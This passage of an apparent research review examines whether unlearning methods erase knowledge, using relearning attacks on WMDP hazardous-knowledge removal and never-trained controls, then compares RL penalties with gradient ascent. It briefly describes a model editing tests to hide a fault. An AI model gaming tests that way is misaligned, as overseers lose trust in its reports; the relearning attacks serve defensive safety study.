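Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining on part of the forget set often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components reverted much less, though Xiao and colleagues only plot the values for these components and don't state them. The pattern was the same for NPO and RMU, and for gradient ascent on a quarter, half or three quarters of the forget set.

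They also derive a formula for the share reversed along component k after T retraining steps:

share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a positive constant. If c σₖ² T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining has reversed 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed about 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps. The formula assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small weight changes and that the retraining text produces the same dominant components as the forgotten text.

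The measurements are less decisive than they look. The dominant components already carry most of the activity, so a change that affected all components in proportion would also show up mainly there. Unlearning changed the minor components very little, so calculating the share of that change that was reversed means dividing by a small number, and random variation can distort the result.

### Unlearning through minor components

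Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) is a more direct test. Before calculating the unlearning loss, it removes the average activation and the largest components from the model's activations, 8 or 32 directions in all, depending on the dataset. The loss then mainly rewards changes along the remaining directions. MCU needs a loss defined on internal activations, such as RMU or "MLP Breaking", which pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks away from their original directions.

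They tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table shows percentage accuracy on two parts of WMDP after unlearning and then after retraining. "Filtering" is Sondej and Yang's removal of common features from each update.

| Method | Cyber security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1, then 57.0 | 29.0, then 69.0 |
| NPO | 23.9, then 57.1 | 25.9, then 66.7 |
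| MLP Breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0, then 52.0 | 29.1, then 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with filtering | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with filtering and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 |

After gradient ascent, retraining restored all or nearly all of the lost accuracy. On biology, accuracy rose to five points above the original model's, so retraining must also have taught the model something, perhaps the question format. Xiao and colleagues did not report how the original model scores after the same retraining, so readers cannot calculate a recovery rate.

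MCU made little difference by itself. Filtering accounted for most of the resistance, and adding MCU lowered accuracy further, to within a few points of the 25% expected from guessing. MCU still helped when the models being compared had forgotten equally well before retraining. On cyber security, it reduced accuracy after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6%. Another addition, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model so that small weight changes have little effect on the loss. Combined with filtering, it did better than MCU on cyber security, with 28.5% accuracy after retraining, but worse on biology, with 31.4%.

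The best evidence that the dominant components matter comes from removing other directions instead. On cyber security, removing 32 random directions left accuracy after retraining at 37.6%, and removing 32 from the middle of the ranking left it at 36.9%, both about the same as filtering alone. Removing the dominant ones lowered it to 31.6%. The explanation is incomplete, however, because when Xiao and colleagues removed the largest components from the biology model but kept the average activation, accuracy after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than without MCU.

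Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on one part of the forget set. For gradient ascent, this brought accuracy on the other questions to 58.6% on cyber security and 64.7% on biology, both slightly above the original model. With filtering and MCU, it reached only 28.7% and 28.0%. They call this attacker strictly stronger than one who simply retrains, but on cyber security it recovered less from the MCU model than ordinary retraining had, so a better attack might recover more.

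## Comparison with models that never learned the material

The number of training steps an unlearned model needs to recover its old answers is hard to interpret without giving the same training to a control model that never learned the material. Relearning speed depends partly on what unlearning left in the weights, but also on how hard the material is, how closely the training text resembles the test, and how large the steps are.

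### Two learning curves

The numbers in this table are invented. Every model starts at 25%, the level of guessing, and then gets the same training.

| Relearning steps | Unlearned model | Control, if the material is hard | Control, if the material is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| 100 | 68% | 40% | 67% |
| 200 | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| 400 | 72% | 70% | 72% |

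The unlearned model reaches 60% after 50 training steps. If a control that never learned the material needs 200 steps to reach the same score, something in the unlearned model's weights saved it 150 steps. If the control reaches 59% after 50 steps, the unlearned model had little or no head start. A tester who never trained a control would see only the unlearned model's scores, which are the same in both cases. By step 400, even the slower control scores almost as high as the unlearned model.

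If the unlearned model learns the material faster than a control that never learned it, the weights still hold something useful, but this may be something less than the facts, such as the field's vocabulary. Slower learning doesn't prove erasure either, because a damaged model may have to relearn grammar before it can relearn facts.

The control should have the same architecture and the same training data apart from the forgotten material. One control may not be enough, because chance affects each training run. Baluta and colleagues therefore average over many possible runs. They define memorization of a passage as the log of its average probability in models trained with it, minus the same figure for models trained without it. For a large model, training even one control takes about as much compute as the original training, which is probably why the cleanest comparisons use small models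 or invented facts.

### Matching the outputs of a never-trained model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a model behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the forget set. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then trained a control with the same architecture on only the English. In a second setting, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four arithmetic operations and its control on only addition and subtraction.

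They then used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p is the teacher's distribution over next tokens and q the student's. It is zero only when the two are identical. The teacher was the never-trained control. One student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, and another started from random weights. In both cases, the loss fell almost to zero, on a mixture that included Korean text.

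Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the control on the forget set for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result for each model at each checkpoint, so that a badly chosen rate would not make a model look ignorant. The student that had known Korean relearned it much faster than the control learned it, while the student that started from random weights learned it at close to the control's speed. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division, and at every learning rate.

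A toy network with two weights shows how models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Its output is a · b · x, where x is the input. A network with a = 0 and b = 5 and another with a = 0 and b = 0.1 both output zero for every input. When training asks for a different output, each step changes a in proportion to b, and the output then changes in proportion to b². The first network therefore starts to learn 2,500 times as fast. Unlearning that sets a to zero gives the right output but leaves b unchanged, and no test of outputs can detect b.

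Even a nearly exact match with a control model's outputs does not show that knowledge was erased. This weakens the evidence for erasure from results such as Negative Preference Optimization's high forget quality on TOFU, because forget quality measures only outputs. Outputs that clearly differ from the control's can still show that unlearning failed.

The experiment used no negative updates. The student was trained toward an exact target by ordinary gradient descent, so overshooting cannot explain why the Korean survived. The training was also substantial. In the language setting, it made one pass over the pretraining mixture at the same peak learning rate as pretraining. Once the outputs match, however, this loss does not push the model to change whatever else is in its weights.

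### Copying the outputs into a new network

If the surviving knowledge is in the weights and barely shows in the outputs, a new network trained only to match those outputs should not acquire it. Lee and colleagues tested this with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They produced the teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the text it is meant to forget.

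At the highest learning rate tested, 100 steps of gradient difference raised a Gemma model's average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. Guessing uniformly over Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, close to the 12.4 that MaxEnt reached. Gradient difference made the correct Korean tokens far less likely than uniform guessing would, with a typical probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The model still relearned Korean quickly.

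Students that started from random weights and learned from these teachers relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the control. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. The teacher's performance limits the student's, and any knowledge that shows in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student.

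Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts from the unlearned weights θ and sets

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the result is a fresh random network. The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it regains 95% of its performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

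Resistance to relearning is scored as the share of the gap between the unlearned model and the control, which never learned the material, that UNDO closes. For example, if the unlearned model solved 80% of the forgotten problems after relearning, the control 20% and the UNDO model 35%, UNDO would have closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. In the experiments, this share rose with α, roughly linearly for Korean. The strongest setting matched the control and used 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. The choice of β mattered much less. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work, so the important step seems to be damaging the whole network before repairing it.

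The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights that Google had trained on two trillion tokens. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's hazardous knowledge, but it balanced forgetting against general ability no better than other methods did. Lee and colleagues could repair the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training data, which limited how much they could damage it first. At α = 0.25, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.35 it fell to 37%, and at 0.6 to 25%, the level of guessing. They had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous material, so they could not compare UNDO's relearning speed with that of a model that had never learned it.

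### Filtering the data before training

Removing the material before pretraining directly produces a model that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to keep models from learning the biological knowledge that WMDP tests. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter used a list of suspicious terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. One version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, while a less strict version sent those documents to a small classifier for review. The stricter version removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage of training. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

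The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one to which they had applied Circuit Breaking after training. This method pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original direction. Because Circuit Breaking isn't gradient ascent, the comparison doesn't measure how much better filtering is than gradient ascent. However, earlier work had ranked Circuit Breaking as the best defence against retraining. One variant added latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers, then train the model not to give them.

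In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the WMDP texts for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, more than ten times as long as the models protected after training. The contrast was even clearer when they trained the models on ordinary text from Wikipedia, which quickly undid Circuit Breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

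Before any attack, however, the Circuit Breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions. As in the compression experiment on TOFU, scoring below a model that never learned the material did not mean the knowledge was gone. O'Brien and colleagues also found that choosing the longest option gets 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that hid the options from the model. The filtered models scored at chance on that second test.

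A failed experiment also shows the value of the control. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of the biology texts, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models even harder to teach. Instead, fine-tuning on them often raised the models' scores. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

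The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, and did well when given a research abstract containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without toxic examples.

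The filtered models could presumably still learn the material with enough training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than more training steps, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Methods that aim at slow relearning

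If fast relearning reveals surviving knowledge, developers may be tempted to make slow relearning the goal. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do this for image models. They retrain an unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its error is above the final level at each step:

delay = Σₜ (error at step t − final error)

In an invented example, a model's loss runs 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, and the final level is 0.1. The delay is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.0. A second model's loss runs 5.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1. It returns to the final level one step sooner, but its delay is 4.9 + 0.1 = 5.0. When the error is a loss with no upper limit, gradient ascent can therefore increase the delay just by raising the starting loss. The formula also doesn't subtract the delay of a never-trained control, so it can't show whether a model has become harder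 to train on the material than one that never learned it.

One method combines gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set, and a small amount of random noise in the weights at every step. The test used an image classifier that had to forget a random 30% of its training images. The version with noise but no ascent recognized 50.8% of the forgotten images and 88.1% of the retained ones, compared with 47.0% and 93.0% for a model retrained without the forgotten images. The versions with noise also relearned slowly. Adding ascent to the noise did not improve the results further. A model treated with an older method, SalUn, relearned slowly too, but it recognized only 56.9% of the retained images, so its slow relearning may have come from damage to the model.

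The method had the opposite effect on relearning in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Tran and Woo added noise and ascent to two existing ways of unlearning nudity, and the models then showed less nudity but relearned it slightly faster. With SalUn, the nudity score fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and the relearning delay from 530 to 507. With ESD, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.33 and the delay from 538 to 517. Tran and Woo attribute the faster relearning to the Adam optimizer, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent and a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl.

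A more stable forgetting objective doesn't by itself protect against relearning either. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, replace gradient ascent with a loss that stops when the model is uncertain enough. For each token it is

max(0, τ log V − H(p))

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches τ log V, the gradient is exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, the method takes several repair steps on the retain set, and it raises the weight on retained text whenever performance there gets too low.

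BLADE did well on benchmarks that test a model's outputs. On TOFU, with a small Llama model and 1% of the data to forget, it cut the average probability of the correct answers to 0.002, compared with 0.166 for a control model that never saw that data. Its combined score for forgetting and general ability was 0.808, while the control scored 0.655. A benchmark that ranks an unlearned model above such a control rewards making the correct answers less likely than they would be if the model had never seen the data.

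When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained the model on the original forget data, BLADE's performance degraded. They think their training moves the model only just far enough to remove traces of the forgotten text from its token predictions. The design may contribute to this, because BLADE freezes the original weights and trains only small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, about 0.2% of a seven-billion-weight model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that switching off the adapters restores the original model, which lets a developer reverse a mistake. But anyone who obtains the model with its adapters still separate can also recover everything this way, without training.

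### The cost in computation and general ability

Baluta and colleagues expect a model trained without a small forget set to perform about as well as the original, so a noticeable drop in general performance after unlearning is damage from the method. The approaches that came close to matching a never-trained control all used a large share of the computation needed for a full training run.

| Approach | Computation | General ability | Relearning |
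|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, English and Korean model | 100 steps | English loss up from 4.94 to 5.08 | Fast |
| Distillation into a random network | As many steps as pretraining | Limited by the teacher | Close to the control in some cases |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% of retraining | Aims for 95% of the teacher's | Matches the control |
| UNDO on Gemma-2-2B | 300 million tokens, about 7 hours on one H200 chip | About 5 points lower on MMLU | Slower than before, no control |
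| Filtering before pretraining | Full pretraining, plus under 1% for the filter | No observed loss | Resists 10,000 steps |
| BLADE | 1.5–2 times as long as most unlearning methods, with less memory | About equal to the control's on TOFU | Degrades |

Filtering costs much more once a model exists, because a developer who then discovers a problem has to pay for the whole training run again and search all of the data for the unwanted material. UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data. Distillation may add little cost for companies that already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, since they could unlearn the material first.

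### Unable to erase, or aimed at the wrong weights?

These results could mean that negative updates cannot erase knowledge, or that the updates researchers tested were too weak, too local, or too constrained by the retain term.

The strict version of the first explanation is hard to defend. Deeb and Roger's attack could not recover most of the invented birthdays after gradient difference, and Guo and colleagues left much less to recover when they applied gradient difference to selected blocks of layers. Negative updates also can't be the whole problem, because Lee and colleagues' student kept its head start in relearning Korean after training without any.

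Raising the learning rate doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic setting, after gradient difference with a learning rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to forget. At 0.000008 it solved 1.5%. At 0.00002 it solved none, but its accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to retain, had fallen from 88% to 18%. At 0.00003 it solved 28% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems, so forgetting did not increase steadily with the learning rate.

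Runs that let general ability fall should show whether the retain term protects the forgotten knowledge. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues switched off BLADE's constraint on retained text, a model unlearning the Harry Potter books scored zero on questions about them, but its score on retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.092. With the constraint on and gradient ascent as the forgetting loss, the model scored 0.006 on the books and 0.060 on retained knowledge. These scores measure only outputs, so they don't show whether retraining would have brought the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger retrained models that unlearning had begun to destroy and recovered much of what the models had learned in pretraining. In Xu and colleagues' harshest runs, retraining failed to restore performance, but those models had lost almost everything else too.

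The evidence best fits the explanation that gradient ascent changes the wrong weights. Minor Component Unlearning, which steers updates away from the largest directions of internal activity, left less knowledge to recover when combined with other filtering. UNDO damages every weight, including those that no longer affect the output on forgotten text, and the more damage it did, the harder the knowledge was to relearn. Gradient ascent probably changes such weights very little, however long it runs.

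UNDO combines random damage with a long repair, so its success doesn't prove that damage from gradient ascent would fail. A direct test would be to run gradient ascent without a retain term until general ability collapsed, then repair the model by distillation from a teacher that doesn't show the forgotten knowledge. The repaired model and a control that never learned the material could then both be trained on it. If their relearning curves matched, gradient ascent would have been strong enough to erase the knowledge, and the retain term would have been preserving it.

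## How a penalty in reinforcement learning differs from gradient ascent

A penalty in reinforcement learning follows the same gradient as gradient ascent, but the two differ in how often they act on an output, what replaces that output, and when training stops.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models follow the policy gradient. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, write it as

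∇J = E[A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output the model has just produced, π(y | x) is the probability of that output, A is its advantage, and E is the average over many prompts and outputs. Training moves the weights in the direction of ∇J. An output with an advantage of −1 contributes −∇log π(y | x), which is the step gradient ascent would take on the same text.

### The output has to appear first

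Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the model trains only on outputs it has just produced. Suppose the model has one logit for each whole output and chooses among outputs as it does among tokens. Developers want to remove an output that has probability p. Each step of gradient ascent lowers that output's logit by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. An on-policy penalty of −1 lowers the logit by the same amount, but only when the model produces the output, which happens with probability p, so it lowers the logit by an average of ηp(1 − p) per sampled output.

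| Probability of the output, p | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Average on-policy penalty, p(1 − p) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 1,000 |

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this average. If the bad output gets a reward of −1 and all others get 0, the average reward is −p. With that as the baseline, the bad output has an advantage of −(1 − p) and every other output has an advantage of +p. Reinforcing the other outputs also lowers the bad output's logit slightly. The two effects on that logit add up to −p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p², which is −p(1 − p) again.

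A penalty on a rare output is as strong as an ascent step, but it applies only when the model produces that output. With two possible outputs and η = 0.1, lowering the probability of one from 1% to 0.1% takes about 12 ascent steps. About 12 on-policy penalties have the same effect, but the model has to produce roughly 4,500 outputs to receive them. The next tenfold drop takes about 12 more penalties and ten times as many outputs.

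This should make erasure less likely, because training on the output almost stops while the model can still produce it. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) also slows down as an output becomes rare. However, gradient ascent's extra steps may damage the model more than they erase knowledge. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, unlearning survived retraining when it happened before general performance noticeably declined, so a few updates that do little damage could in principle erase more than many destructive ones.

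### One bad output in a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose seven of eight outputs get a reward of 1 and the bad one gets 0. The mean is 7/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so the bad output has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and each good one has about +0.38. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) derives the general formula for a wrong answer, −√(k/(G − k)), where k of the G answers are correct. Rewards of +1 and −1, as in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), give the same result because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the bad output's advantage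 is about −2.47.

GRPO therefore penalizes a lone bad output more than twice as strongly as a plain penalty of −1. But only about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a bad output at p = 0.01 (1 − 0.99⁸), and only 0.8% do at p = 0.001. In the other groups, every output has the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *The Halt Vector* (2026), which also uses groups of eight, notes that a problem whose outputs all have the same reward contributes no gradient. Averaged over all groups, GRPO lowers the logit by about 0.026η per output at p = 0.01. This is more than the 0.0099η from a plain penalty, but still 38 times smaller than the decrease from gradient ascent.

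The same rule stops training when a behaviour is too common. If the model misbehaves 95% of the time, two thirds of groups contain only misbehaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that GRPO collapsed on one small model organism because there was too little contrast between outputs.

These numbers assume a reward that only records whether the output is bad. A reward model that grades quality will rarely give eight equal scores, so most groups produce an update, but in groups without the bad output, the update doesn't target that output. Not all developers divide by the standard deviation, either. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a version of GRPO that doesn't, so the lone bad output would have an advantage of only −7/8.

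### Rewarded alternatives

Gradient ascent has no target for what the model should write instead. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so every penalty comes with an equal total reward for other outputs to the same prompt. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) gives the change in the logit of any output b, in a model that has one logit per output:

Δh_b = η(A_b − Cπ_b)

C is the sum of the advantages in the group, π_b is the probability of b, and A_b is zero if b is not in the group. Under GRPO, C is zero, so the logits of outputs outside the group do not change. With penalties alone, C is negative, and those logits rise in proportion to the outputs' probabilities. RRV and colleagues prove a related result, that a single negative update moves probability mostly to the other likely options.

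Rewarding an alternative output should make erasure less likely, because once the model mostly produces that alternative, the penalized output hardly ever appears and training leaves whatever produced it unchanged. Lee and colleagues' student relearned Korean quickly even though it had been trained on an exact target for its outputs.

Rewarding some outputs can make others less likely, even if nobody penalizes them. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems. On the Minerva benchmark, its accuracy with a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. They found that learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. A smaller model in the same family also gradually stopped solving problems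 by writing code, although code had initially been the more accurate approach on Minerva. If rewards can suppress a useful skill, they might also suppress an unwanted one. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test how quickly the lost solutions would return with retraining, so those solutions may have become unlikely without being erased.

### Clipping and the drift penalty

GRPO takes a limit on its updates from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, it tracks the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains that a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the update once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training can lower a token's probability from 1% to about 0.8%, after which further steps on the same batch stop pushing it down.

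Clipping prevents the runaway growth that ruins models under gradient ascent, which should also make it harder to reach whatever stores the knowledge. But the limit resets with each batch, so eleven batches that each lower an output's probability by a fifth reduce it more than tenfold if the output appears in all of them. Developers who take only one step per batch never trigger the limit, because ρ is still 1 when they compute the gradient.

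The limit also applies only to text in the batch. Nguyen and colleagues tracked a separate set of outputs from the original model and found that more and more of their probability ratios left the permitted range, while the ratios in the training batch stayed stable. Clipping also changes the direction of training. In *What are Key Factors*, the clipped update was similar in size to the on-policy gradient but pointed about 47 degrees away from it. A large change elsewhere in the model could in principle remove the knowledge, or just damage something else.

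Many versions of GRPO also subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This pulls the outputs back towards those of a model that still has the knowledge, which also makes erasure less likely. The best trade-off between reward and divergence multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If one output has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0, its odds are multiplied by exp(−1/β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.000045 for β = 0.1. The probability of the penalized output never reaches zero, but with a small β it becomes so low that training would hardly ever sample that output again.

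The drift penalty pulls least on outputs that were rare to begin with. If the reference model produces an output 1% of the time, removing it completely and keeping the others in proportion adds a divergence of only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that this form of divergence hardly penalizes a model for abandoning outputs. Some developers omit the penalty altogether. The drift penalty therefore offers little protection for a rare behaviour or the knowledge behind it.

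### Whole outputs instead of fixed text

Gradient-ascent unlearning uses the same forget-set passages on every pass. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new text each time, often hundreds of tokens long, and GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program, and all eight open with the same correct analysis of the fault, but one then edits the tests to hide it. If the attempts are equally long, the positive advantages of 0.38 from the other seven cancel the penalty of 2.65 on the shared opening. The penalty remains only on the text after the attempts diverge, starting with the decision to edit the tests.

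A penalty targets the model's choice to edit tests far more precisely than its knowledge of how to edit them. The model still needs that knowledge because users sometimes ask it to edit tests, and the other attempts don't train it to forget. By this argument, a penalty should mostly change the model's disposition, perhaps only in contexts that resemble the training prompts.

The cancellation is rarely this exact. *TTPO* (2026) explains that the penalty also falls on correct tokens in failed attempts, and that rewards for successful attempts normally offset this. When they don't, the penalty can make correct answers less likely too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers could fall, or barely rise, during GRPO. The analysis in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*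 (2025) covers models that use search tools over several steps, and concludes that wrong responses do the most harm of this kind when they are unlikely or closely resemble correct ones.

Varied wording could make erasure more likely. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that gradient ascent on paraphrased questions left no names that their tests could recover, and on-policy training produces paraphrases automatically. That variety may not be enough, however. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that a few sampled penalties teach a model to avoid the particular outputs it has tried instead of the whole region of bad outputs. Its argument uses a different normalization from standard GRPO, but the problem is general because a group of eight samples covers a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

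### Training on wrong answers only

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested training with penalties alone. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model produced eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. The negative-only version gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and left correct answers out of training. A positive-only version rewarded correct answers and left out the wrong ones. Both versions used clipping but no drift penalty.

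They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Training | MATH, 1 / 16 / 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 / 16 / 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 / 16 / 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 91.6 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 22.2 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 85.1 / 100.0 |
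| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 92.4 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 29.3 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 87.6 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 86.2 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 21.7 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 80.3 / 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 90.6 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 28.4 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 85.1 / 97.5 |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on a single attempt almost as much as GRPO did. They also kept the model's success rate at 256 attempts at or above its original level, whereas training on correct answers lowered it on all three tests. MATH is better evidence than AIME, where the gain over the untrained model was two problems out of 30. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes in 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses.

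The results for Qwen3-4B bear more directly on hidden knowledge. This model can reason at length in a "thinking" mode or answer without it, and Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking turned off. After negative-only training, it solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems in one attempt and 98.0% when given 64 attempts. In thinking mode, the untrained model scored 94.5% and 97.8%. Training on correct answers did not improve its scores. The ability was already in the weights, and penalizing wrong answers made it available in non-thinking mode, where the model had not been using it.

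Zhu and colleagues use the softmax gradient to explain why diversity is preserved. They argue that a negative update barely moves a token the model is almost certain of, that it shifts probability to alternatives the model already favours, and that the updates end once the model stops making the mistake. They conclude that the method corrects errors "without erasing fundamental knowledge". Gradient ascent shares the first two properties and can still wreck a model, so the third separates the methods. Their formula gives a gradient of size p(1 − p) for a single sampled token with probability p, because it differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm. The loss they trained with divides by the token's earlier probability, so the gradient for a sampled token has size 1 − p at the first step, and p(1 − p) describes the average over samples.

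The experiment shows that negative updates can leave a model's useful knowledge largely intact. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge behind wrong answers, because nobody tested whether the model could quickly relearn its old mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also found that entropy, the spread of the model's predictions, stayed close to its original level. But entropy doesn't identify which alternatives remain, and Pass@256 could stay the same if the model became unable to solve some problems and able to solve others. Still, wrong solutions use much of the same mathematics as correct ones, so if on-policy penalties routinely destroyed the knowledge behind the penalized text, they should have harmed correct solutions too.

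On-policy sampling slows the damage but does not rule it out. After hundreds of training steps, performance with negative-only training declined noticeably. A version that also rewarded correct answers, at a tenth of the weight, did not have this problem. Zhu and colleagues chose Qwen models because they already reason well, and a model with weaker alternative responses might do worse.

### Penalties as a counterweight

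Penalties may work differently when the same training run also rewards good outputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) took the answers a model gave at the end of training and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative parts of the update would make those answers more or less likely. With NPO on TOFU, the negative updates moved the model steadily towards its final answers. In the PPO and GRPO runs, rewards moved the model towards its final answers and penalties mostly moved it away.

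Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring, though they note that their measure can't show whether this leads to better answers. If they are right, results from NPO may not carry over to GRPO even when both penalize the same text. *What are Key Factors* reports that negative-advantage samples align better with the direction of the whole update than positive ones do. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, which compares parts of an update with where training ends up, but neither paper measures whether knowledge survives.

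### Predictions

The formula p(1 − p) predicts that once a penalized behaviour is rare, each further halving should take about twice as many sampled outputs as the one before. Gradient ascent on recorded examples should instead halve it at a steady pace. GRPO's normalization speeds up the decline under a penalty but keeps the doubling. A much faster decline than predicted would mean that penalties on other outputs, or rewards for alternatives, also suppress the behaviour.

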